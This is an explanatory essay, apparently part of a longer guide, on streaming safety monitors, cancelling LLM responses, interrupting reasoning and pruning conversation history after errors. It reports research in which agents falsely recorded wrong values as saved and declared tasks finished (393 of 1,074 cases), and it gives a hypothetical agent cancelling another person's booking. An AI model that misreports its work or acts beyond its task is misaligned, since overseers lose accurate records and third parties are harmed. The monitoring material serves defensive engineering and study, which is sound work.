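The provider's definition of harm may also differ from the operator's. Qwen3Guard-Stream has a strict and a loose setting, which treat borderline content differently. For the 4-billion-parameter version on user prompts, Kavumba and colleagues list an F1 of 73.0 on the ToxicChat test set when strict and 81.7 when loose. On the Aegis test set, the strict setting scores higher, at 85.9 compared with 75.5. Only the definition of "unsafe" differs between the two settings. An operator who runs its own monitor can change that definition or retrain the monitor on its own examples, but an operator who relies on a provider's score can change little besides the thresholds.

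Providers can also monitor the stream and act on what they find. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on partial outputs to predict harm, much as StreamGuard is, and Wei and colleagues list a later version among the monitors that read activations. A provider's monitor can therefore use information from inside the model, possibly including the hidden reasoning. The wrapper receives only the outcome, such as the stop reason on a declined Claude response. If providers returned a running risk score with the stream, wrappers could benefit from internal monitoring without seeing the activations or the reasoning.

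## What does stopping the stream prevent, and what has already happened?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the wrapper can cancel the stream. With many providers, this stops the model from generating more text. Cancelling can't undo what has already happened, such as the user reading part of the response or a tool sending an email.

### From the alarm to the closed connection

After an alarm, the wrapper stops passing text to the user. This takes effect immediately because the wrapper sits between the provider and the screen. It then closes its connection to the provider. If the signal to close takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, a model writing 80 tokens a second will have produced four more tokens, which the wrapper can discard.

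When a wrapper closes a stream, some providers stop the model and others let it finish. OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one API, lists which providers do which. OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, among others, stop generation and billing immediately. With Google, AWS Bedrock, Groq, Mistral and Alibaba, among others, the model keeps writing and the operator pays for the complete answer. The operator also pays in full for any request made without streaming. The difference between providers is largest for runaway answers. If the length limit is 20,000 tokens and the wrapper cuts off a loop at token 600, it saves up to 19,400 tokens with a provider that stops the model and none with one that doesn't.

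OpenRouter's *Streaming* had the same list in June 2026 as in November, so the list may lag behind changes at the providers. OpenAI's documentation matches the list for ordinary responses but makes an exception for long tasks run in "background mode". OpenAI keeps these responses running if the connection drops, so that the client can reconnect later. Closing the connection therefore would not stop the model, and the wrapper has to send a separate cancel request, which according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response* works only for background responses.

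Even an explicit request to cancel may not always work. Jha (2025) reported on a Microsoft forum that he cancelled a background response from GPT-4.1 within a second, and that it first appeared as cancelled but a few minutes later appeared as completed, with the full text. This is one user's report from July 2025, but an operator can easily repeat the test.

Google's documentation also matches the list for ordinary streams. *Interface GenerateContentConfig* describes the abort signal in Google's JavaScript library as a client-only operation, so the wrapper stops receiving the stream while the service keeps running and charges for the usage. Google's newer Interactions API can stop a task that is running in the background when it receives a cancel request, though the status may take a moment to change, according to *Background execution*. An operator who wants to interrupt a Gemini model can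 therefore start the answer as a background task, stream its events and cancel it explicitly.

Cancelling a stream can leave the operator unsure of its cost. Joao_Abrantes reports in *Cancelling Stream Does Not Show Usage* that after a GPT-5 mini stream was cancelled at 20 pieces, neither the cancellation reply nor the stored response included a token count. OpenAI replied that usage figures come with the final event, which a cancelled stream never reaches, although OpenAI's billing system still records them. OpenAI later deployed a fix, but the same test still returned no token count. The wrapper can estimate the cost of the visible text from its length, but not the cost of hidden reasoning.

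Hidden reasoning also limits how much output an interruption can prevent. It made up 61% of the output in Microsoft's GPT-5 sample, so if all of it came before the answer, a wrapper that cancelled at the first visible word would have prevented at most the other 39%.

It may also be impossible to continue a conversation from a cancelled response. In the OpenAI forum thread *Response Id for canceled streams before completion*, a developer got an error when trying to do this with the cancelled stream's identifier. An operator who normally relies on OpenAI to store the conversation history would need to keep its own copy of the partial text to use it.

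### Showing text at once or holding it back

How much bad text a user sees depends on whether the wrapper shows text as it arrives or waits for the monitor. Suppose the model writes 80 tokens a second, and the monitor checks after every 50 tokens, takes 0.3 seconds per check, and detects a fault at the first check that includes it.

If the wrapper shows each token as it arrives, the worst case is a fault that begins just after a check. The model writes 50 tokens before the next check and another 0.3 × 80 = 24 while the monitor decides, so the user sees up to 74 tokens of faulty text, or roughly 300 characters. In the best case, the fault begins with the last token before a check and the user sees 25 faulty tokens. If the wrapper holds each chunk until the monitor approves it, the user sees none of the faulty text. The first chunk takes 50 / 80 = 0.625 seconds to write and 0.3 seconds to check,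 so the first words appear about 0.9 seconds late.

With *n* tokens between checks, a speed of *s* tokens a second and a verdict time of *v* seconds, the two quantities are

faulty tokens shown at once ≤ *n* + *s* · *v*

delay from holding = *n* / *s* + *v*

The first is the second multiplied by *s*. The operator can accept the delay or the exposure, but to reduce either one, the operator has to check more often or get verdicts faster. The table applies this to a 500-token answer, with times counted from the model's first token.

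| What the wrapper does | First text appears | Answer complete | Faulty tokens shown, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows text at once, checks every 50 tokens | 0 s | 6.25 s | 74 |
| Shows text at once, checks every 10 tokens | 0 s | 6.25 s | 34 |
| Holds chunks of 50 tokens | 0.93 s | 6.55 s | 0 |
| Holds chunks of 10 tokens | 0.43 s | 6.55 s | 0 |
| Holds the whole answer | 6.55 s | 6.55 s | 0 |

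Holding chunks barely delays the end of the answer, because the monitor can check one chunk while the model writes the next. Smaller chunks shorten the initial wait but require five times as many checks, which creates more chances for a false alarm. About three of those checks must also run at once. The zeros also depend on the monitor recognising the fault from the first faulty chunk. If it needs a second chunk, it will already have released the first.

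OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page for its Guardrails library, describes only two modes. By default, the user waits until all checks on the complete answer have finished. In streaming mode, text appears immediately while the checks run, and OpenAI warns that violating content may appear briefly. It recommends this mode for low-risk applications where speed matters. For many other applications, holding short chunks until they are checked is a reasonable compromise between the two, since a delay of less than a second is much easier to tolerate than one of six seconds.

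OpenAI's general guide to streaming adds that partial answers are difficult to moderate, which may affect which uses OpenAI approves. An operator can request moderation scores with an answer, but OpenAI sends them only after the model has finished, too late to interrupt the answer.

After an interruption, the wrapper can clear the faulty text from the screen and show a notice instead. This helps if the user hasn't read the text yet, but it helps less if the application was reading the answer aloud or another program was already processing the first part. The same applies when Anthropic's own classifiers stop a stream, since the wrapper may already have displayed the text that arrived before the refusal.

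### Tools that have already run

If a tool runs in the operator's own software, the model's request to use it arrives in the stream, and the tool doesn't run until the wrapper acts on that request. The wrapper can wait for the complete request, check the details and reject it. Interrupting the stream can therefore prevent the action entirely.

Providers also run some tools on their own servers while the model is producing the response. OpenAI's stream, for example, includes events for file searches and code execution already in progress, so a monitor that reads these events may be too late to prevent the work. Closing the connection may prevent the next call, but it won't recall a search query already sent to an outside website or restore a file the code has overwritten.

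Suppose an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, is cancelling hotel bookings for a customer. It cancels one at token 200, and at token 260 the monitor detects that the booking belongs to someone else. Stopping the stream prevents further cancellations, but the first booking stays cancelled until someone restores it. If the wrapper also deletes the call from the history, the model loses its only record of the cancellation.

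Tools on the operator's side can also keep running after the response that called them has ended. GPT-6 can keep working while the application runs a tool, and OpenAI leaves the application to manage the pending work. A wrapper that cancels the response therefore has to stop the tool separately. Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, handles part of this by passing an abort on to sub-agents and external tool calls, though not every tool can stop halfway. The delete request in Google's Interactions API removes the record of the interaction from Google's servers, but it doesn't recall an email the agent has already sent.

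For irreversible actions, asking for approval beforehand is safer than relying on an interruption. A background task on Google's API can pause with the status "requires_action" until the application confirms a tool call, and OpenAI's API has a similar approval step. Approval delays every such action somewhat, whereas an interruption adds a delay only after an alarm. For sending money or deleting data, the extra wait seems well worth it.

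### Does cutting the reasoning short help?

Stopping a response can prevent harm but leave the user without a useful answer. A wrapper might also stop a model that has reasoned long enough, to get its answer sooner.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model's reasoning is cut short. They let each model finish reasoning about a problem, then went back to points between 10% and 90% of the way through that reasoning, inserted an interruption and let the model continue from there. The problems were in mathematics and programming, and the main results cover the open-weight models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

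In one test, researchers cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy was generally higher the later they stopped it, so partial reasoning is useful. On hard problems, however, an early stop sometimes made the final answer up to ten times longer, because the model continued reasoning in the answer. In programming tasks, it often did this in code comments. The number of reasoning tokens cut therefore overstates the reduction in total output. Forcing the answer to begin in the required format tended to shorten mathematical answers, but also made them less accurate.

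Asking the model to hurry worked well on easy problems. On hard ones, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and returned a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call "panic". Accuracy fell by as much as 30%.

They also tried correcting the problem statement while the model was reasoning. For example, a programming task might first allow scores of 0 or more, and the correction would raise the minimum to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late, often because the model questioned it and kept solving the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the correction came from the user, eliminated the drop on two easier mathematics sets but only reduced it on the harder tasks. Putting the correction in a new user message worked slightly less well than inserting it into the reasoning.

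A wrapper on a closed API can't do most of this. Wu and colleagues needed to read the reasoning and insert text into it, which closed APIs didn't allow. If a wrapper cancels a call to such a model during hidden reasoning, it gets no partial answer, and a second call may have to start over.

A wrapper can do more where the API shows the reasoning text. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, built StreamStop, which decides when an agent has reasoned enough to choose its next action. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the reasoning so far, and an added, separately trained component chooses whether to wait or stop. If the component chooses to stop, the wrapper can cancel the rest of the stream and ask the main model for an action based on the reasoning it has kept.

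To train StreamStop, Oh and Lee recorded full reasoning and then asked the model to act from prefixes of it at 16-token intervals. A stop at checkpoint *t* earns

*γ*^*t* if the action matches the one after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that penalises waiting. With *γ* = 0.99, waiting ten more checkpoints is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a match by a factor of at least 1 / 0.99¹⁰ = 1.106, for example from 80% to 88.5%. The operator can change *γ* later without training again.

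Oh and Lee tested StreamStop on WebShop, where an agent shops for a product that matches a request, and ScienceWorld, where it does science tasks through text commands. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with reasoning tokens per task in brackets. The fixed budget is the higher of two limits they chose on validation tasks at *γ* = 0.99, and StreamStop uses the same *γ*.

| Task and model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Fixed budget | StreamStop |
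|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 13.2% | 43.0% (5,945) | 35.7% (2,119) | 42.8% (3,464) |
| WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 18.3% | 34.5% (5,374) | 32.5% (1,599) | 36.3% (3,263) |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 32.0% | 52.1% (45,380) | 50.1% (12,562) | 49.2% (21,665) |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.9% | 47.1% (10,980) | 45.4% (6,500) | 46.1% (8,977) |

On WebShop with Qwen, StreamStop used 42% fewer reasoning tokens and succeeded almost as often, while the fixed budget did clearly worse. On ScienceWorld with the same model, the fixed budget used far fewer tokens than StreamStop and did about as well. Learning when to stop seems to help on some tasks, but a fixed budget is worth trying first.

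The saving also depends on whether the provider stops charging when the client cancels. Google charges for an ordinary Gemini stream even after the client aborts it, so stopping Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that way would save time but no money, and the request for an action would add to the bill.

*ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's internal activations instead of its text. At every token, a detector estimates whether the model has already reached a correct solution and is now repeating or rechecking it. When the detector's score passes 0.5, ROM goes back to the nearest sentence or line break, discards the text after it, adds a cue for the final answer and lets the model finish.

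A detector like this could learn to stop after the first attempt, since 273 of the 284 training responses were correct on the first try. To prevent this, Wang, Liu and colleagues added examples in which a wrong attempt comes before a right one. Across five models and five test sets, ROM shortened responses by 28% to 77%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved in 22 of the 25 combinations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's average response fell from 1,969 tokens to 627, and accuracy rose from 98.9% to 99.8%.

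A wrapper on a text API can't run ROM, because it can't access the activations or rewind the response and continue it. It is less clear how much detection accuracy a good text monitor would lose. A simple classifier using only words and word pairs distinguished text before the first correct solution from text after it 63.4% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a basic classifier on the activations. A language model reading the whole text would probably do better than the word-pair classifier, as StreamStop's small reader suggests, but ROM's experiments don't compare such a model with an activation monitor on equal terms.

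### Errors that agents correct themselves

An interruption can also stop an agent just before it fixes its own mistake. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs by agents that used websites and desktop programs. Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps.

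In one run, an agent had to enter a departure airport on Delta's website but typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead. It detected the mistake on the next step and reopened the site three steps later. A monitor that stopped the run at the first wrong click would have prevented very little harm and kept the agent from recovering. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, there was no recognisable point at which the agent detected its error, so a monitor can't always wait for the agent to report a mistake.

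Agents recovered from errors more often in the runs that used desktop and browser programs (659 of 1,202 errors, or 55%) than in the separate set of web tasks (66 of 201, or 33%). The two sets used different models, and the web recordings had no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries harder to confirm. The recordings come from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, and newer agents may recover more often.

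These figures don't show that waiting is better than intervening, because Duan and colleagues didn't rerun the same errors with help. They do suggest a rough way to decide. Let *r* be the chance that the agent recovers, *L* the cost of stopping an agent that would have recovered, and *D* the extra damage from letting an unrecoverable error continue. Stopping is better when

(1 − *r*) · *D* > *r* · *L*

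At the 33% recovery rate for web tasks, the wrapper should stop if *D* is more than about half of *L*. At 55%, the threshold rises to about 1.2 times *L*. A wrong click usually does little damage, so the wrapper can wait a few steps. A payment to the wrong account does so much damage that even a high chance of recovery wouldn't justify waiting.

Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, which uses the goal and up to five recent steps, including screenshots where available, to predict whether an agent will recover. On a combined measure of accuracy for both outcomes, it scored an average of 9% higher, in relative terms, than the best existing method. A wrapper could use a prediction like this in place of the average *r* if it has access to enough of the agent's work.

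### Steering instead of stopping

OpenAI's mid-turn steering lets a wrapper correct a response without cancelling it. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, it works on the GPT-6 family over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. The API queues the correction while the server finishes the current output item, such as a message or a tool call, and any tool work already running on OpenAI's side. The server then starts a new response that includes the correction. If this cuts the original response short, that response ends as incomplete, with "steered" as the reason.

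Steering keeps work that a cancellation might throw away, so it suits an agent that has misunderstood a requirement but is otherwise doing well. It is a poor way to stop harmful text, because the rest of the message that the model is currently writing may still arrive, and the wrapper has to hide it. Steering also doesn't change text already sent, undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have started. If the model is waiting for a tool result from the application, the correction doesn't take effect until that result arrives.

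Acceptance of the message also does not mean that the model has acted on it. A queued correction belongs to the current connection, and OpenAI warns developers not to assume that it survives a disconnection. The wrapper should therefore keep a record of what it sent. It should also check the new response, because the models Wu and colleagues tested often read a late correction but did not follow it.

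## When does removing text from the history help?

After an interruption, the wrapper still holds the faulty text and can either include it in the next request or leave it out. The same choice arises when an answer finishes normally and the operator finds an error in it several messages later. The model computes each new answer from everything in the request, so an error left in the history becomes part of the input. Removing the faulty text can help a great deal, but it can also remove facts the model needs, and it doesn't undo anything an agent has already done outside the conversation.

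### How old errors lead to new ones

Long tasks are hard even if old errors have no influence. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps right in a row with probability *p*^*n*. The chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about 69 steps at *p* = 0.99, and after about 23 steps at *p* = 0.97. Errors in the history can cause a small drop in accuracy like this, which shortens the tasks a model can finish.

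Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a fall in accuracy reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. For example, if the history gave 41 instead of 40 and the next number was 5, the right answer was 46.

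When the history contained only correct answers, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue text consistently with what came before, so after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories.

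Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were then about as accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because reinforcement learning trains them to solve the task instead of continuing a pattern. The history also left out their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to old answers.

Reasoning protects a model less when the earlier error is a failed attempt at the same problem it has to solve. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a failed attempt at a problem and told them to check it before writing their own solution. The problems covered mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and strong open-weight models solved each one on some tries but not others. On the mathematics sets, one failed attempt lowered the accuracy of most open-weight models by roughly 10 to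 20 percentage points. The table shows results for four of the models on two of these sets.

| Model | AIME 2024, no attempt shown | AIME 2024, one failed attempt | HMMT 2025, no attempt shown | HMMT 2025, one failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

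The strongest models lost little or nothing, and their small differences are hard to interpret because one set had only 10 problems and the other 21. The Qwen3 result is more interesting because models from the same family were unaffected in the running-total task. In that task, a model could work out each turn without relying on its old answers, whereas the prompt here made it read and judge the failed attempt first, which probably gave the error more influence.

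Cheng and colleagues looked for traces of that influence in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after the model saw a failed attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written without it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks even when they told the model that the attempt was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, but the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy in those cases.

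An error does more damage when it is repeated in the history. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted the same wrong answer several times as the model's own reply, with no objection from the user. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 37% on average. On other tests, three small open-weight models lost between 10% and 42% of their accuracy after one planted mistake, and between 24% and 62% after five. When Gemma 2 2B got a hard science question wrong, it chose the planted answer 45% of the time after two repetitions and 98% after ten. The planted answers in these multiple-choice tests were random wrong options, so the models had no particular tendency to choose them beforehand.

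A good answer in the history also makes later responses less varied. When Nam and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the same open-ended questions 50 times each, it normally gave about 49 different responses per question. With five copies of one of its own responses in the history, it gave about 8. An operator who wants a substantially different answer should probably leave the first one out of the request.

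Real users rarely let the same wrong answer pass five times, although someone who pastes the same error message into a chat after each failed bug fix comes close. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated records of failed agent runs for signs that earlier mistakes had led to later ones. They estimate that this happened in about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in text), 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant). The figures are rough because someone had to judge what caused each failure.

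### Ways to prune a conversation

Suppose a vegetarian user is flying from Perth to Australia's capital for two days and asks for a hotel. The model answers that the capital is Sydney and suggests a hotel there. The user asks for a restaurant nearby, and the model recommends one in Sydney. The user then asks what to do on a free afternoon. The wrapper detects the error before sending this third question and has several options.

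| Option | What the model receives before the third question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Both questions and both answers | Two answers point to Sydney |
| Delete a turn | Both questions and the restaurant answer | The restaurant is still in Sydney |
| Truncate from the error onward | The first question | The error is gone, but the user still needs a hotel and a restaurant |
| Truncate from the start (sliding window) | The restaurant question and answer | Sydney stays, while the destination and the diet are lost |
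| Summarise | "A vegetarian is visiting Sydney, the capital, for two days" | An accurate summary of the conversation repeats the error |
| Rebuild from facts | "Perth to Canberra, two days, vegetarian, no hotel or restaurant yet" | The error is gone and the useful facts remain |
| Start afresh | Nothing | The error is gone, but so is the city |

Deleting only the sentence that contains an error is often not enough, because later answers may depend on it. The wrapper also has to find and remove those answers, or cut everything after the error. Rebuilding the history from facts gives the best result here, but the wrapper needs a reliable source for "Canberra" and a record of what the user asked for. An application that keeps its bookings or form fields in a database already has such a record, but a general chatbot usually doesn't.

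Sliding windows work well when each step depends only on the latest state, such as a running total. Sinha and colleagues found that a shorter window let Gemma 3 12B keep its total correct for many more turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier work helped less. Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

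The wrapper can also ask a model to clean the text, but this takes at least one more call. Cheng and colleagues tested revising, where the model rewrote the failed attempt, and filtering, where it planned its own approach first and then kept only the steps that were correct and useful. On hard science questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.2% without a failed attempt in the history and 35.7% with one. Revising raised the score to 46.9%, and filtering raised it to 54.9%. Filtering probably did better because the model made its plan before seeing the error. Leaving out the attempt would have taken fewer calls and been slightly more accurate than either method.

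Pruning also affects the price of the next call, because providers discount only the unchanged beginning of the text. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, resending a fully cached history of 40,000 tokens costs 4 cents. If the wrapper deletes a 500-token answer that began at token 2,000, the 37,500 tokens after it no longer match the cache, and the call costs about 38 cents. Cutting everything from token 2,000 onward instead reduces the cost to a fifth of a cent. The higher price applies only once if the provider caches the new version, but it recurs if the wrapper edits early text on every turn.

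### Deleting an error or asking the model to ignore it

Telling the model to disregard a mistake can fail, though it is simpler than removing the mistake from the history. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared such instructions with several kinds of pruning. In one example, the model correctly answers that toads are frogs, but changes its answer when the user insists that they are different species. When the user asks it to forget the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge alone, it still gives the wrong answer.

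Shnaidman ran this test on seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. That makes 14 pairs of model and dataset. For each question, the main measure was

gap = *p*(wrong answer after the repair) − *p*(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

A gap of zero means the user's pressure no longer affects that answer. A repair counted as successful for a pair only if the average gap was between −0.025 and 0.025, and accuracy, confidence and two other measures were close to their values in a clean conversation.

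| Repair | Old conversation kept | Successful pairs, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | All | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | All | 2 |
| System message warns about the claim | All | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | All | 3 |
| Neutral summary | Part | 11 |
| Task rebuilt from facts | Part | 12 |
| Fresh conversation | None | 14 |
| Truncation of all turns with pressure | None | 14 |

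The perfect scores in the last two rows are unsurprising. Once the wrapper deletes all the pressure, the model receives nearly the same text as in the clean conversation, so it should give nearly the same answer. The results for the summary and the rebuilt task are more informative, because those methods kept part of the conversation and still worked most of the time.

The strict threshold also makes verbal resets look less effective than they often are, though operators still can't rely on them. With Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, pressure raised the average probability of the wrong answer from 9.6% to 92.6%, and a verbal reset brought it down to 10.7%. On MMLU-Pro, the same reset lowered it only from 97.1% to 34.3%, compared with 8.1% in a clean conversation.

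Removing only some of the messages that applied pressure helped partially. In five pairs with large gaps, the average was 0.462 with the full history and a reset request. It fell to 0.408 without the most insistent user message, to 0.278 without the two most insistent, and to 0.001 only when every message that applied pressure was removed.

One alternative to deletion was effective. When Shnaidman kept the whole history but added a block of trusted evidence, accuracy rose to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a plain reset request. The evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, so this is the best case. A wrapper with a database or another good source could still do the same, especially when it can't identify which parts of the history are safe to remove.

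These results come from fairly small models without long reasoning, and the histories mixed the user's pressure with the model's own wrong replies. Newer API models may be better at ignoring earlier text when told to. Still, the experiment suggests that when the wrapper knows which text is wrong and doesn't need it, deleting it is a safer default than adding an instruction to ignore it.

### When a clean history isn't enough

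Removing an error from the history can restore a model's earlier ability, but it doesn't make the model better at the task. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. In its experiments, models had to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a set word count and several compulsory phrases. After each draft, a program reported every remaining fault, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them.

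On the word-count tasks, 84.8% of failed runs contained at least one draft identical to an earlier one. To test whether the history caused this, Jiang and colleagues took 83 points where Llama 3.1 8B had repeated a draft and 120 where GLM-4 9B had. They continued from each point twice, once with all the earlier drafts and feedback and once with only the task, the current draft and the current fault report.

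| Change after removing earlier drafts | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft is new, not a repeat | +42.2 points | +49.2 points |
| Next edit changes the length in the right direction | +32.5 points | +25.0 points |
| A later draft repeats an earlier one | −33.7 points | −27.5 points |
| Final text meets every requirement | +10.8 points | +5.0 points |

Removing the history made the drafts' word counts change again, mostly toward the target, but final success reached only 21.7% for Llama and 8.3% for GLM. Hitting an exact word count was hard for these models. The current draft also stayed in the request, and *Contextual Drag* suggests that even one failed attempt can make a model's later attempts worse. Removing the draft as well might have worked better, but this experiment didn't test that.

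On other tasks, removing the history changed the share of new drafts by between −60.6 and +36.0 percentage points across nine combinations of model and task. Final success changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight of them, and the ninth had too few cases to be useful. An operator who measures only whether the next answer is different could easily overestimate the benefit. Stronger models seldom needed help on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement in 99.8% of runs on average, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 99.0%.

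Removing old text can improve accuracy even though that text may also contain evidence that the model needs later. Su, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Is Multimodal*, had an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash search the web for answers to difficult questions. Whenever the agent's working text passed 64,000 tokens, the software pruned the older part in one of several ways. Accuracy across four text benchmarks was 69.0% with the full history, 72.6% with a sliding window, 73.1% with summaries and 73.7% when the software discarded the older part completely. Discarding it may have helped by letting the agent start again after a bad line of search.

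Most of the gain came from one benchmark, where pruning raised accuracy from 59.8% to between 71% and 74%. On another, keeping the full history worked best. On a benchmark that required searching through images, all three kinds of pruning lowered accuracy from 27.3% to about 24%, while a method that kept the original images alongside a compact picture of the older text raised it to 31.7%. These agents were not recovering from a known error, so the results mostly show the harm of removing useful material. An operator can reduce that harm by deleting the model's failed conclusions and keeping the documents and images it found.

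### When the error is also in the outside world

Suppose the travel assistant has booked the hotel in Sydney. The wrapper can replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" in the history, but the booking stays in Sydney. The history now looks correct, so nothing in it prompts the model to change the booking.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this kind of mismatch. In the first, an agent filled in a plan, such as a week's meals or venues, by looking up the right value for each slot. The researchers stopped 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value. They left the saved plan unchanged, prepared four versions of the history, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each. The score was the share of the next few empty or wrong slots, usually three, that were correct at the end.

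| Version of the history | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the wrong value | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note naming the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 43.7% |

The rewritten history did worse than the unedited one even though it contained the correct value, which suggests that the models weren't simply copying the values they saw. It probably did worse because it marked the slot as finished, so the model didn't return to it. The truthful note contained the same value but also indicated that the plan still needed correcting.

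This explanation is incomplete. Only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost with the rewritten history came from the slot in question, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the loss at the other slots. The note also came in a user message, while the false record was part of the agent's own work, and models may take a user's correction more seriously. Most runs used all 24 steps allowed, which may also have affected the size of the difference.

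The wrapper needs the correct value to write such a note. In a further test, a note with only the correct value kept most of the benefit, but one that pointed out the error without giving a replacement had no clear effect. A monitor that can only detect that something is wrong should therefore look up the answer, or have the agent look it up, before using a note.

The second experiment reversed the design by keeping the history fixed and changing the world. It used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications with a shared database. The researchers stopped runs just after an agent had successfully changed the database. They then independently varied whether the change was really there and whether the history reported success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks the same two models went on to complete.

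| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| **History reports success** | 28% | 49% |
| **History reports failure** | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the history matched the database, whether the step had succeeded or failed. A false report of success probably led them to skip a necessary step, and a false report of failure often led them to repeat a completed one. In tasks where the step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. With six more models added, the effect was clear in all eight except GPT-4o mini. The wording may account for part of the difference, because the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a confirmation.

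The researchers created these mismatches on purpose, but agents also produce them on their own. In the runs that supplied the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's own record had confirmed as saved.

A wrapper should therefore treat text and actions differently. It can usually delete a false statement if nothing else depends on it. Before deleting a turn that includes a tool call, it should check whether the call's effect still exists. If it does, the wrapper can either undo the effect and then delete the turn, or keep the turn and add a truthful note. If the wrapper deletes the record of a hotel booking that still exists, the agent may well book a second room. Pakhomov and colleagues tested altered reports, not deleted ones, but the risk seems similar.

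### Restoring the history and the workspace together

Restoring both the history and the outside world to a point before the error avoids a mismatch between them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents working on files. Before each model decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the contents of the working folder. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note on what it has learned, including approaches that failed. The system restores the conversation and files to that checkpoint without rerunning the earlier steps, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

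The main test was MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments that the same team wrote, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. With GPT-5.4, the full system completed 87.8% of the assignments, compared with 62.2% for an agent that kept working from its current state. Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time.

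| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Rewinding the conversation without the files was much worse than not rewinding at all. The agent then had a history from before its mistake and files from after it, a mismatch much like those in AppWorld. Leaving out the note was also harmful, presumably because the agent had no record of what had gone wrong and tried it again. Pruning a failed attempt should therefore leave at least a short account of the failure. This fits with the research on old errors if the note includes the lesson but not the faulty work.

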